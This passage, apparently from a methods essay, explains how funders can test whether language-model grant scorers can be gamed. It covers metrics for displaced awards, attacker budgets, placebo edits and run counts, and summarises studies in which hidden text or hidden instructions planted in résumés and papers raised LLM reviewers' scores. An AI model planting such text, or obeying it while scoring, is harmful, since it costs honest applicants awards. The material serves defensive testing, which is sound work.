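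In pools that mixed candidates with five and ten years' experience, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a weaker candidate up by 3.0 places on average and a stronger one, who had less room to rise, by 1.5. But the weaker candidates moved up in only 41 per cent of rounds, compared with 59 per cent for the stronger ones. Taken together, the average and the frequency show that when the sentence did work for a weaker candidate, it must have raised them by at least seven places on average, enough to take someone near the bottom of the pool close to the top.

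Dividing the gain by the standard deviation makes results from different scoring scales comparable, but the tester has to say which standard deviation was used. In the first EPSRC call that Thelwall and colleagues studied, a gain of 0.3 points equals 0.37 standard deviations of the reviewers' scores and slightly more than one standard deviation of the model's averaged scores. If one application in five wins, scores follow a bell curve and only one applicant manipulates the score, a 0.3-point gain raises that applicant's chance of winning from 20 per cent to about 32 per cent using the reviewers' standard deviation, or about 58 per cent using the model's.

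The wording of the instructions also affects the spread of scores. For the first ESRC call, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.29 with long instructions and 0.47 with short ones. If a manipulation added the same number of points under both, its effect measured in standard deviations would be about 60 per cent larger with the long instructions.

The share lifted over the line, L, is closer to what funders care about. It depends on how many applications sit just below the line, so the tester needs to know where the line will fall, which is partly a matter of luck. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites a 2006 study by Mayo and colleagues, which found that the top-ranked proposal in one competition would have missed the cutoff between 9 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it. It would be sensible to calculate L for several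 plausible lines and report the range.

L also assumes that other applicants' scores stay fixed. This is reasonable for one manipulator in a large competition, but when many applicants manipulate their scores at once, the funding line rises and some manipulators displace only each other. Honest awards displaced, D, accounts for both effects.

### Ten manipulators among a hundred applicants

For example, a funder might have 100 applicants, whose scores follow a bell curve, and fund the top 20. If nobody manipulates their score, the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean and each applicant has a 20 per cent chance of an award.

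Now suppose one applicant, whose honest score follows the same distribution as everyone else's, gains 0.3 standard deviations through manipulation. He needs an honest score only 0.54 standard deviations above the mean to reach the old cutoff. About 29.4 per cent of applicants have an honest score that high, so manipulation raises his chance of reaching the cutoff by nearly half.

If ten applicants do the same, about 2.9 of them clear the old cutoff instead of 2. But 18 honest applicants also clear it, so nearly 21 people qualify for 20 awards and the cutoff rises to about 0.875. At the new cutoff, the manipulators win 2.83 awards on average and the honest applicants win 17.17, about 0.8 fewer than without manipulation.

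The same calculation for other numbers of manipulators gives a pattern that D alone would make hard to see.

| Manipulators | A manipulator's chance | An honest applicant's chance | Honest awards displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 19.9% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 28.3% | 19.1% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 24.2% | 15.8% | 2.08 |
| 90 | 20.8% | 13.2% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 20.0% | none left | 0 |

Fewer honest awards are lost with 90 manipulators than with ten because only ten honest applicants remain, but each of them has lost about a third of their chance of funding. If everyone manipulates, each applicant's chance returns to 20 per cent, so no one gains from the effort. A tester who reports D should therefore also report how many honest applicants shared the loss.

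Baxi and colleagues observed much the same saturation. When all ten résumés described equally experienced candidates, adding a sentence of praise to one of them raised it about four places in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. The gain shrank as more résumés carried the sentence, and the success rate approached zero once about eight of the ten did. They conclude that testing one attack at a time can badly misjudge how vulnerable a system is. A funder can use a test with one manipulator to estimate how much the first applicant to try a trick would gain, and a test with several to estimate the harm to everyone else.

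D does not measure how much merit the funder loses in each swap. In the example with ten manipulators, the loss is quite small. The extra winners would have scored between 0.57 and 0.84 without manipulation, and the honest applicants they displace scored between 0.84 and 0.875, so no swap lowers merit by more than about 0.3 standard deviations. Reviewers agree so poorly near the line that many panels would not notice the difference, though the swap is still unfair to the displaced applicant. A manipulation that raises a score by two standard deviations could replace a strong applicant with one well below average, and D would still count it as one displaced award.

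### What a manipulator can spend

Any measure of how far a score can be gamed needs a stated attacker budget, which covers what the manipulator knows about the system, how many times they can try a version and see its score, how much time and money they have, and what they may change. Without that budget, a claim such as "this system can be gamed by 0.3 points" is incomplete, because the result depends on who is trying and what they have to work with.

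The formulas in the patent show why. Higgins and colleagues give one version in which the tester makes the same change to every essay, and another in which the tester tries every combination of tricks on each essay and keeps the highest score. If T(B) is the set of manipulations that a budget B allows, the second version is

G(B) = (1/N) Σ [max over t in T(B) of s(t(xᵢ)) − s(xᵢ)].

G(B) never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget only adds manipulations to the set. The average and maximum gains apply to different applicants. An applicant who read about a trick online and used it without seeing any scores could expect the average gain from that trick. To get the maximum gain for his own text, he would need to see the scores of many versions before choosing one.

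*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden text in résumés. It assumes that applicants have full control over the PDF and know that employers use automated screening, but don't know the system's design or instructions and cannot query it. This seems realistic for most job applicants but may underestimate what grant applicants can do. If a funder relied on published criteria and a downloadable model, as Thelwall and colleagues did, an applicant could build a fair imitation of the system and score any number of drafts. A system that withstands one blind attempt might fail after a few hundred informed ones, so testers should report the gain in score for different levels of knowledge and numbers of attempts.

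The amount of money at stake determines how much an applicant would rationally spend on gaming the score. If a manipulation raises the chance of a £50,000 award by 9.4 percentage points, it is worth about £4,700 to an applicant who cares only about the money. A test that allowed the manipulator only an afternoon and no outside help would be a poor measure of how far that applicant could game the score.

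### Why susceptibility needs responsiveness beside it

A system that gave every application a 4 would have a score gain of zero under any budget, but it would be useless for choosing between applications. A funder that focused only on reducing susceptibility could end up with something close to this, because an easy way to make a scorer harder to manipulate is to have it use less of the text.

The second quantity to report is therefore responsiveness, or how reliably the score moves when merit really changes. The tester again uses matched pairs, but this time makes a change d that damages the application, such as deleting the sampling plan. The average fall is

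R = (1/N) Σ [s(xᵢ) − s(d(xᵢ))],

and the tester should also give the share of pairs in which the sound version scored higher, because an average can again hide an erratic pattern.

Suppose padding the impact claims raises a proposal's score by 0.3 points in each of two systems. In the first, deleting the sampling plan lowers the score by 0.3 points, so padding can fully make up for a missing plan. In the second, deleting it lowers the score by 1.5 points, and padding recovers only a fifth of the loss. Most funders would much prefer the second system, though both are equally susceptible to padding. The ratio of the gain to the loss, G/R, summarizes this difference, but it becomes meaningless as R approaches zero, so it cannot replace the two figures.

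Agreement with expert scores is limited evidence of responsiveness, partly because experts disagree. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), Ulf Sandström and Mike Thelwall argue that low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any outside system can match them. Reviewers' scores are also a doubtful measure of merit. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* cites a review of 105 studies which found that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

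A model's scores can correlate with expert scores for reasons that have little to do with the research plan. Sandström and Thelwall had models score 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Thelwall and colleagues report that the best model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when it read only the title and summary, and at 0.24 when it read the full text. With so few applications, the difference could be chance. But if the extra pages, where an applicant would explain the methods, did not improve agreement, the model may not have been responding to the methods at all. A more direct test is to damage the methods and see whether the score changes.

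### Forty-two deliberate defects

For *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (March 2026), Thorne, James and colleagues obtained six full EPSRC proposals from one university's School of Computer Science. Two had been funded, one had been rejected and three were awaiting decisions. The team devised 42 defects and introduced them separately, so that each damaged version differed from the original in one known way.

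The defects fell into six groups. Funding defects included inflated budgets and missing justifications for costs, and timeline defects included tasks squeezed into impossibly short periods. For competency, the team removed key staff or weakened the evidence of their skills. For impact, they replaced relevant stakeholders with irrelevant ones or cut the long-term outcomes. Clarity defects included unexplained acronyms, vague methods and missing statements of novelty. For alignment, meaning how well a proposal fits the call, they rewrote the call documents instead of the proposals, for example by adding a demand that the proposal did not address.

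Then they had an OpenAI open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, review the versions in three set-ups, giving each a score from 1 to 6 with comments:

- The baseline read the guidelines, the call and the whole proposal at once, often more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes).
- The section-level set-up reviewed four groups of related sections separately, so that the model had less text to handle at a time.
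- The "Council of Personas" had the model write five reviews in different roles, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, rank them without knowing which role wrote which, and combine them as a council chair.

A defect counted as detected if the review's comments criticised it or an obvious consequence of it. Three other language models judged this by majority vote, with half credit for ambiguous cases. A person also judged 50 of the cases. Two of the models agreed with the person on all 50, and the third agreed only fairly well.

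Across 7,347 reviews of damaged versions, the detection rate was 21.2 per cent. The section-level set-up had the highest average detection score, at 0.29. The others each scored 0.17, including the council, despite its extra computing. The following detection scores come from the study's counts of verdicts, with half credit for partial detections.

| Group of defects | Baseline | Section-level | Council |
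|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Funding | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Timeline | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Impact | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Competency | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Clarity | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Over all three set-ups, Thorne and colleagues report 0.41 for alignment and 0.06 for clarity. No review mentioned the changes to acronyms or the removal of connecting words. The team suggest that the model inferred the missing meanings from context, as its training encourages, and so reported no problem. Experienced EPSRC reviewers whom the team consulted beforehand had complained about exactly such gaps, and the model also failed to flag random abbreviations. Both findings count against treating the model's ability to fill in gaps as a strength, as some readers would.

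The alignment figure somewhat overstates the model's ability to find flaws in proposals, because those edits were made to the call documents. Thorne and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on many genuine calls and could therefore detect an odd one, which wouldn't help it detect a flaw in a proposal that wasn't in its training data. Without the alignment group, the detection score is about 18 per cent.

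### Reliability and its limits

The team also measured how consistently each set-up scored, using the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than between repeated runs on the same text. It is 1 if repeated runs always agree and 0 if the scores are all noise.

| Set-up | Variance between texts | Variance between runs on one text | ICC |
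|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Council | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Section-level | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A single baseline score is therefore mostly noise. Averaging six baseline runs cuts the noise variance (the square of the standard deviation) from 0.80 to 0.13 and gives an ICC of about 0.49, so a funder could match the section-level set-up's reliability this way. Averaging would make the baseline's scores more consistent, but it would not help the baseline detect more defects.

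The study measures whether systems respond to defects, not whether applicants can manipulate their scores. Every edit was meant to weaken the application or its fit with the call, and a good system should have detected it. No edit was meant to raise a score without raising merit, so the number of the 42 defects a system caught doesn't show whether it would follow hidden instructions. The results do suggest where applicants have little to gain from honest work. If the software never penalises an undefined acronym, an applicant who cares only about the software's score has no reason to define one.

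Even as a measure of responsiveness, the headline rate is indirect, because it counts comments. A model can criticize a budget and still award the same score, or lower the score without giving the reason. Since the score determines the outcome in grant scoring, a funder repeating the study should make the change in score its main measure.

Thorne and colleagues state most of the other limits themselves. They tested one family of models on six proposals from one institution, which they say rules out strong statistical claims. Some defects, such as swapped acronyms, were stress tests that no real applicant would produce, so they regard their detection rates as upper bounds on sensitivity. Confidentiality also restricted them to a model small enough to run offline, as in the study by Thelwall and colleagues.

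### How many runs a test needs

The variance between runs determines how small a gain a tester can detect. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula meant for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two versions of the same applications:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) ÷ δ².

Here n is the number of applications, K is the number of runs on each version, and δ is the smallest gain the tester wants to detect. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs for the two versions, and ω² is the variance of the true gain from one application to another. For a test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first term is about 7.85. (At the 5 per cent level, a manipulation with no effect would look effective, in one direction or the other, 5 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent power,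 the tester detects a real effect of size δ four times in five.)

For a single application, there is only one true gain, so ω² is zero and n becomes the number of paired runs, each with one run on the original and one on the manipulated version. With the baseline's variance of 0.80, detecting a gain of 0.3 points takes n = 7.85 × 1.60 ÷ 0.09, or about 140 paired runs. With the section-level variance of 0.49, it takes about 86. Because δ is squared, detecting a gain of 0.1 points would take nine times as many. If a tester scores each version five times and sees no difference, that is very weak evidence that the manipulation has no effect.

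Those 140 paired runs, however, establish only that the manipulation works on that one application. It may do nothing for the next. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the true gain averages 0.3 points and has a standard deviation of 0.3 between applications. At the baseline's noise level, the formula then gives three quite different designs:

- With one paired run on each application, the tester needs 148 applications.
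- With ten paired runs on each, the tester needs 22 applications and 220 paired runs in all.
- With unlimited runs on each, the tester still needs at least eight applications.

More runs average out the noise in each application's score but don't reduce the differences between applications. With only six proposals, as in the EPSRC study, a test could not reliably detect an average gain below about 0.34 points, however many runs it used. Running the model again is easier than finding another confidential proposal, so testers will be tempted to add runs and report a large total. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, repeats Evan Miller's warning that treating repeated samples as independent understates the uncertainty. In Miller's data from a reading test with many related questions per passage, the correct error bars were three times as wide as those calculated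 as if the answers were independent.

He also advises against turning down the model's randomness as a shortcut. That can change the average score as well as how much scores vary, and the tester would be measuring a system that the funder does not use.

Noise can create apparent gains as well as hide real ones. Suppose a tester writes ten versions of an application, all with the same true score, scores each once with the baseline system and reports the highest score. On average, that score will exceed the true score by about 1.4 points, if the noise follows a bell curve and the scores are not capped by the top of the scale. The essay formula that keeps each essay's maximum has this flaw when the scorer is a language model. A tester can avoid it by choosing the best version on one set of runs and measuring its gain on a fresh set. Similarly, a tester who tries 20 ineffective manipulations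 at the 5 per cent significance level should expect about one false positive. The *evalci* library corrects for this across every comparison made, including any that a user might otherwise leave out of the report.

### From susceptibility to expected harm

A serious weakness that nobody exploits costs no honest applicant an award. To estimate the harm, the tester also needs to know how common manipulation is. If a fraction p of N applicants manipulate, and manipulation lifts a share L over the line, then roughly

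D ≈ N × p × (1 − p) × L.

The formula includes the factor (1 − p) because some of the people manipulators displace are manipulators too. For the earlier example, it gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.094, or 0.85, close to the 0.83 from the full calculation. The overestimate is somewhat larger when manipulation is widespread.

Nobody appears to have published a count of manipulation in grant applications. The best figure for p comes from recruitment, where Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at Duke University and the recruitment firm hireEZ, searched 196,682 real résumés for text that only software could read. Their detector first looked for signs such as tiny type or letters the same colour as the page, then used a language model to classify whether the hidden text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés. The share flagged was 1.19 per cent in a set from July 2024 to November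 2025 and 0.91 per cent in another that went back to 2019.

If p is 1 per cent and the gain is 0.3 standard deviations, as in the example, honest applicants would lose about 0.9 awards in a competition with 1,000 applicants and 200 awards. A funder might consider that loss tolerable, or at least smaller than the errors its reviewers already make.

Zhang and colleagues call their rate a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some hidden text. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. After checking flagged résumés by hand, they estimated that about 14 per cent were false alarms, such as watermark fragments. Excluding these would put the rate slightly below 1 per cent. They also found no hidden text in a sample of 100 résumés that two detectors had passed, but that result is compatible with hidden text in up to 3 per cent of all passed résumés. The real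 prevalence of hidden text could therefore lie anywhere from just under 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. The count excludes visible manipulation, such as inflated claims.

The kind of manipulation matters too. Duke's announcement, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), describes the 1 per cent as containing hidden instructions designed to trick the AI. According to the study itself, more than 90 per cent of these résumés contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, which applicants were already using in 2019 against ordinary keyword searches. Only about 140 résumés, or 0.07 per cent of the total, contained hidden instructions.

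Suppose that hidden keywords raise a score by 0.3 standard deviations and hidden instructions raise it by 2, again with one applicant in five successful. These gains are invented because the team chose, on ethical grounds, not to test whether any of the hidden text worked. Among 10,000 applicants, keywords used by 1 per cent would displace about nine awards to honest applicants, and instructions used by 0.07 per cent would displace about five. Keywords would do more damage despite their smaller gain because more applicants use them, so a funder that ranked its weaknesses by score gain alone would fix them in the wrong order.

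Prevalence also changed over time in the longer-running set, staying between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until 2023, rising to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and falling to 0.67 per cent by late 2025. Kingery reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The rate could still fall because the total number of résumés grew even faster. A higher count means more work for the staff who have to inspect suspicious files, but an honest applicant's chances depend on the rate.

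Grant applicants may behave differently from job applicants. They apply under their own and their university's name, often to a funder they will need again, which should make them more careful than someone sending out a hundred résumés. But an award is also worth far more than a job interview. A funder without data of its own could calculate the harm if 1 per cent of applicants game the score and if 10 per cent do. In the 100-applicant example, honest applicants would lose 0.09 or 0.83 awards per round. The funder should also expect the share to rise from 1 per cent towards 10 if applicants learn that a trick works.

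## Running controlled manipulation attempts

Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organisation, ran an early challenge of this kind, inviting writing experts to fool its essay-marking software, e-rater. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) reports how they did. Seven years after the challenge, e-rater began scoring the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for entry to postgraduate study.

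The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and some of ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including cue words it looked for. ETS asked them to write two essays for each of two exam questions, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain their predictions. Two trained readers then scored the 63 essays on the GRE's six-point scale, without knowing which way any essay was meant to mislead the software.

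Of the 30 essays that writers expected e-rater to overrate, it scored 26 higher than human readers did, eight of them by at least two points. Powers and colleagues found the widest gaps where writers had repeated the same paragraphs several times. Other overrated essays rambled or reasoned badly but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Writers were much less successful at getting scores that were too low, managing it with 10 of 24 essays. Powers and colleagues report that later versions of e-rater send essays with that kind of repetition straight to human raters.

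The design still has strengths. The writers committed themselves to predictions, the readers didn't know them, and ETS published the failures along with the successes. But the study had no honest version of each essay for comparison, which would have shown how much the writers' manipulation changed the score. In the 14 failed attempts to get a low score, e-rater matched or exceeded the readers' score, so it may have tended to score odd essays higher than the readers did. Some of the 26 successes could then have had little to do with the writers' ingenuity.

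### Fixing what the test covers

A funder running its own challenge should first write down which system it is testing: the model and its version, the instructions, the software that converts PDFs to text, the number of runs it averages, and the rule that turns a score into a decision. Even the wording of the instructions can matter a good deal. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six language models review 984 computational linguistics papers under five sets of instructions. Repeating a batch of reviews with the same instructions typically changed a model's average error against human scores by about 0.02 points on a five-point scale, while changing the instructions shifted it by up to about 0.25.

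If a supplier updates the model partway through the test, the tester ends up comparing two systems. Rescoring some of the unaltered applications at the end would help reveal this.

The test should include the decision rule, because the rule can stop a gamed score from helping the applicant. For the GRE, ETS used e-rater only to check a human reader's score, according to its compendium of GRE research. If the two scores differed by more than half a point, a second person read the essay and the writer got the average of the two human scores. A writer who fooled e-rater under that rule gained only a second human reader. At CRANE, the tool rejected half the applications before anyone read them, so a proposal that fooled it would have advanced to review.

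Testers should work on an isolated copy of the system, with no live applications in it and no internet connection. This protects applicants, but it can limit the testing. Thelwall and colleagues worked in such an environment at UKRI, where only the funder's technical staff could install software, which limited the analyses they could run. An offline copy also can't reproduce a live system that searches the web.

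### Real or synthetic applications

Real applications are better evidence but much harder to get. They contain unpublished ideas, budgets and details of named colleagues, and applicants submit them for assessment without expecting a red team to read them. Thorne and colleagues relied on volunteers from their own institution and did all the processing on its computers. To limit the risk of plagiarism, the reviewers who annotated the proposals saw only some sections of each, on an offline device. So they couldn't judge whether the sections fitted together, and an inflated claim in one section may be obvious only to someone who has read the budget in another.

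Volunteers may also offer their better work. Two of the three proposals with a known outcome had won funding, although Thorne and colleagues put UKRI's recent award rate at 19 per cent. Three proposals are too few to establish a pattern, but researchers have little reason to volunteer their failures. Funders' archives contain many unsuccessful applications. In Thelwall and colleagues' data, for example, the applications that reviewers scored too low to reach a panel would be a good source of weak proposals, if the applicants consented.

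Synthetic applications avoid the privacy problem, and testers can share them freely, but they are less realistic. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much this can matter in paper review. They had a language model plant 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 published AI papers, then checked whether automated review systems caught them. Their own system, which reads a paper in three increasingly detailed passes before writing a review, caught more than 70 per cent of the contradictions in papers' main claims in at least one of four reviews. When they tested it on papers withdrawn because of genuine errors, it raised a concern similar to the admitted error in only 26 per cent of cases.

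Subject matter probably explains part of that gap, since the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics. But human raters also found that 34 per cent of 50 sampled planted passages did not flow from the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to catch. A synthetic grant application written by a language model could mislead in the opposite direction, because even a deliberately weak one will probably be fluent, leaving cosmetic edits little to improve.

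The model may also have seen real text in training. Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their conference papers, and Thorne and colleagues reduced it by using recent, unpublished proposals. Comparing two versions of one application cancels some of the effect, because both resemble whatever the model has seen. But if the model associates a text with a successful project, it might score it highly whatever the tester changes, and the test would then understate the effect of manipulation. Web access makes the problem worse. Teo and colleagues switched off their system's literature search for the withdrawn papers because it might have found the retraction notices online.

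It seems best to develop attacks on synthetic applications, which outside testers can use freely, then measure their effect on real applications inside the funder's own environment. Testers can also make weak applications by damaging sound, real ones, as Thorne and colleagues did.

### Matched pairs and placebo edits

The tester makes three versions of each application. The first is unchanged, the second contains the manipulation, and the third contains a placebo, which is an edit of the same length in the same place that should not affect the score. A neutral sentence about how the document is organised could serve as the placebo. All three versions should go through the same software, because re-saving a PDF can alter the text the model receives.

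Suppose an added boast about impact raises the score by 0.3 points and a placebo raises it by 0.2. Two-thirds of the gain then comes from adding text, regardless of its content. Rewarding added text is also a weakness, but a funder that filtered out boastful language would address only the remaining third of the gain.

Hatzel and colleagues used a simpler control, which was to score unedited papers repeatedly. In their gaming experiment, a model reviewed each paper, edited it in response to the review, and repeated this ten times under instructions to make only superficial changes. Scores rose for 36 per cent of the papers. But in the control, 27 per cent of papers ended with a higher score and 28 per cent with a lower one, because the model's output varies. Without that control, the 36 per cent would look far more alarming than it is. Rescoring doesn't replace a placebo, because it can't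 separate the effect of an edit's content from the effect of editing itself.

Testers can learn more from each application by also making a damaged version, as in a test of responsiveness, and adding the manipulation to a copy of that damaged version. If the manipulated copy outscores the undamaged version, the manipulation has caused the system to score a worse version of the proposal above a better one. A funder can recognize this as a failure without a theory of what makes a proposal good.

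A test with 30 applications, five versions of each and ten runs per version takes 1,500 reviews. Teo and colleagues report that their system costs about 50 cents per review. At that rate, the reviews would cost about $750, far less than the experts who check the versions.

### Checking that merit has not changed

Text that people can't see needs no expert check. For visible edits, the tester should ask specialists to compare the two versions, unlabeled and in random order, and say whether either deserves funding more. Some pairs should contain a placebo edit, and others an edit that really damages the proposal. If the specialists miss the damage, their finding no difference in the other pairs is weak evidence that those versions are equally good.

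These comparisons also require a large sample. If specialists make 40 comparisons and prefer each version 20 times, the true rate at which they favour the manipulated version could still be between about 35 and 65 per cent. With an even split across 400 comparisons, the range narrows to about 45 to 55 per cent. The tester should decide beforehand how strong a preference would count as a real difference in merit.

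Hatzel and colleagues had no such check. They had a language model confirm that each edit belonged to a list of permitted types, which should block most fabrication but doesn't rule out that the edits improved the paper. Restructuring, for example, was a common edit and may make a paper easier to follow. The team accept that they can't tell whether the gains came from gaming or improvement, and call for human reviews of both versions.

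The distinction may explain a disagreement with earlier work. Hatzel and colleagues describe a study by Baumann and colleagues in which a single request to improve a paper in light of AI reviews raised its scores substantially. When Hatzel's team removed the parts of that request that could invite deeper changes, the gain nearly vanished. Perhaps the papers in the earlier study had actually improved, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

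If specialists prefer the manipulated version, the tester should ask why. A specialist who points to a clearer account of the method has probably found a real improvement, but one who can only say that the proposal sounds more convincing may have been misled by the same changes that raised the automated score.

### What each tester knows and may spend

A test should set each tester's knowledge, number of attempts and costs in advance. Three levels would cover most applicants.

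| Access level | What the tester knows | What the tester may do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside applicant | The call, the published criteria, and that software scores applications | Submit one version without seeing a score |
| Prepared applicant | Also the kind of model and any public description of the system | Score drafts on a home-made imitation, within a fixed budget |
| Insider | The exact model and instructions | Score a fixed number of drafts on a copy of the real system |

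The e-rater writers fell between the first two levels, since they had a detailed description of the software but had to predict its scores. Hatzel and colleagues tested something close to insider access, because they used the same model and instructions for both the reviews that guided the edits and the final scores. They did not test whether the edited papers would also score higher with another model, so an applicant who guesses wrongly about the funder's system might gain less. That should not reassure funders much, since applicants can imitate a system built from public criteria.

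Testers should log every attempt before they see its score, along with the hours and money it took, and keep failed attempts in the log. Hatzel and colleagues' superficial edits lowered the scores of 22 per cent of papers, and an applicant who can't see the score has to accept that risk. The log should also record when the software reports the manipulation, since being caught may harm an applicant more than a low score. The analysis should use one average gain per application, however many times the tester scored it.

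### Attack families

Testers can group manipulations into families by the weakness they use.

| Family | Weakness | Suitable placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions aimed at the model | The model receives the funder's instructions and the application as one text | Neutral text hidden in the same place |
| Surface style and length | The model rewards features that often accompany good work | As many edits, with no change in polish |
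| Unsupported claims of novelty or impact | The model takes the applicant's word for a strength | A neutral sentence of equal length |
| Invented evidence | The model can't check facts | A true but irrelevant fact |
| Matching to the rubric | The model rewards mention of a criterion without evidence that the project meets it | Text of equal length without the rubric's terms |
| Coordinated multiple applications | Each application gets its own chance of a lucky score | The same number of unrelated applications |

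Manipulations of surface style have been studied the longest, mostly in essay marking. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program built to show that even incoherent essays could get high scores from several automated markers if they contained the right features. Hatzel and colleagues' edits also mostly changed surface style, but their effect was much milder.

The evidence on unsupported claims is indirect. Teo and colleagues compared which subjects models and human reviewers commented on. When commenting on a paper's strengths, models with simple instructions matched people more closely than purpose-built review systems did. The team suggest this is because authors state their strengths openly, so a model can simply extract them. If so, an applicant who asserts a strength without support may get credit for it. This is a guess about grants, but a matched pair of applications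 could test it with little effort.

Hatzel and colleagues also ran their editing loop with permission to fabricate results. Scores rose for 36 per cent of papers, about the same share as with superficial edits, but fell for 28 per cent. The editing model rarely used the permission and mostly added to the methods sections. The team suspect that its safety training held it back, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper. A person willing to lie carefully would face neither obstacle, so this result probably understates the danger of fabrication.

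Thorne and colleagues found that their automated reviewers often raised detailed points about compliance topics, such as data protection and environmental sustainability, where experienced UKRI reviewers usually just noted that the applicant had covered them adequately. A tester could therefore try rubric matching by adding a standard passage on these topics to see whether it offsets a flaw in the science.

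Coordinated applications need a different kind of test, because the tester has to run a whole round with and without them. One weakness is that coordinated applicants can benefit from random variation in scores. Suppose three colleagues submit near-identical proposals to a system as noisy as Thorne and colleagues' baseline, which scored each proposal once. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of the three scores would exceed the proposal's true score by about 0.76 points on average. Averaging ten runs per application would cut this to about 0.24, so the funder can reduce the weakness without changing the model.

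### Hidden instructions in 50 rejected papers

Teo and colleagues tested the first family. They took 50 rejected papers, most of them submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. After the conclusion of each paper, they added text that was hidden from human readers and meant to influence a language model. They then compared four automated systems' reviews of the papers with and without this text, on a ten-point scale. One system gives no score, so they also had a separate model, GPT-4.1, predict a score from the comments in each review.

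The last column below divides the change in each system's own score by the standard deviation of its original scores.

| System | Own score, before → after | Mean change (standard deviation) | Change in the predicted score | Own change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review (the team's own) | 6.44 → 6.70 | 0.26 (1.85) | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| AI Reviewer | 6.68 → 8.00 | 1.32 (1.09) | 0.72 | 1.1 |
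| AgentReview | 5.68 → 6.11 | 0.43 (0.69) | 1.68 | 1.2 |
| LLM-Review | none | none | 2.42 | none |

On average, the team's own system looks safest. Its mean change of 0.26 across 50 papers can't be distinguished from zero. But the changes varied enormously from paper to paper. Teo and colleagues read the reviews and found that this was because the system had detected the planted text in 8 of the 50 cases. It treated most of these as severe ethical violations and the rest as accidents for the authors to remove.

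The published mean and standard deviation are consistent with the eight detected papers losing about 4 points each and the other 42 gaining about 1.1, though other patterns would fit too. If this one is about right, almost none of the papers changed by anything close to the average of 0.26. An applicant had an 84 per cent chance of gaining more than one and a half standard deviations and a 16 per cent chance of being caught. Whether anyone would take that gamble depends on what the funder does to people it catches.

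AgentReview has a similar problem for a different reason. Its scores nearly all fall between 4 and 6, so its gain of 0.43 is larger in standard deviations than the AI Reviewer's gain of 1.32. Teo and colleagues think the small change in AgentReview's scores is probably an artefact of how the system assigns them.

They give two possible reasons why their system caught some of the attempts: it emphasizes understanding the paper before reviewing it, and it received each page as an image as well as text, with the planted words missing from the image. A funder that converts applications to plain text first, as Thelwall and colleagues did, would lose that second clue. The AI Reviewer's comments may have changed less than its score because a final stage combined several reviews without receiving the planted text, and because its review form had a limitations section that the planted text did not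 target.

The experiment had no placebo, so some of the change in scores may be noise or a reaction to any added text, but that can hardly explain a rise of 2.42 points. The system that caught the most planted errors in the same study could still be manipulated in most cases, which is a good reason for funders to test both error detection and resistance to manipulation.

### Starting with weak applications

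Teo and colleagues used only rejected papers. Hatzel and colleagues used both accepted and rejected papers, so readers can see what difference the starting quality makes. Cohen's d in the table is a standardized measure of the average change.

| Papers | Score rose | Score fell | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, only rescored | 25.6% | 29.3% | −0.07 |
| Rejected, superficial edits | 42.4% | 18.9% | 0.32 |
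| Accepted, only rescored | 27.9% | 27.6% | −0.01 |
| Accepted, superficial edits | 32.8% | 24.1% | 0.13 |

The edits helped rejected papers more than twice as much as accepted ones. Accepted papers made up two-thirds of the sample, so the combined figure of 0.20 is closer to the figure for accepted papers. A sample with an even larger share of accepted papers would have almost completely hidden the larger gain among rejected ones.

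Strong applications have less room to rise, and a funder loses little when manipulation raises the score of one that deserved an award anyway. If 20 weak applications each gain a full point and 80 strong ones gain nothing, the average gain is 0.2 points.

The recruitment study of planted praise had more mixed results. Weaker candidates moved up less often than stronger ones, but further on average. Some applications are so weak that no plausible gain would bring them near the funding line. A tester should therefore include some applications far below the line, more just below it and a smaller group above it, and report each group separately. If a triage tool rejects half the field, the applications just below its line are close to average.

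If testers choose weak applications by taking those the software scored lowest on a single run, many will have been unlucky, and their scores will rise on the next run even if nobody alters the applications. Choosing by human score or by the funder's past decision avoids this. Hatzel and colleagues divided their papers by the conference's decision, and the rejected papers' scores did not tend to rise when the papers were rescored unchanged.

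### Which findings carry over to grants

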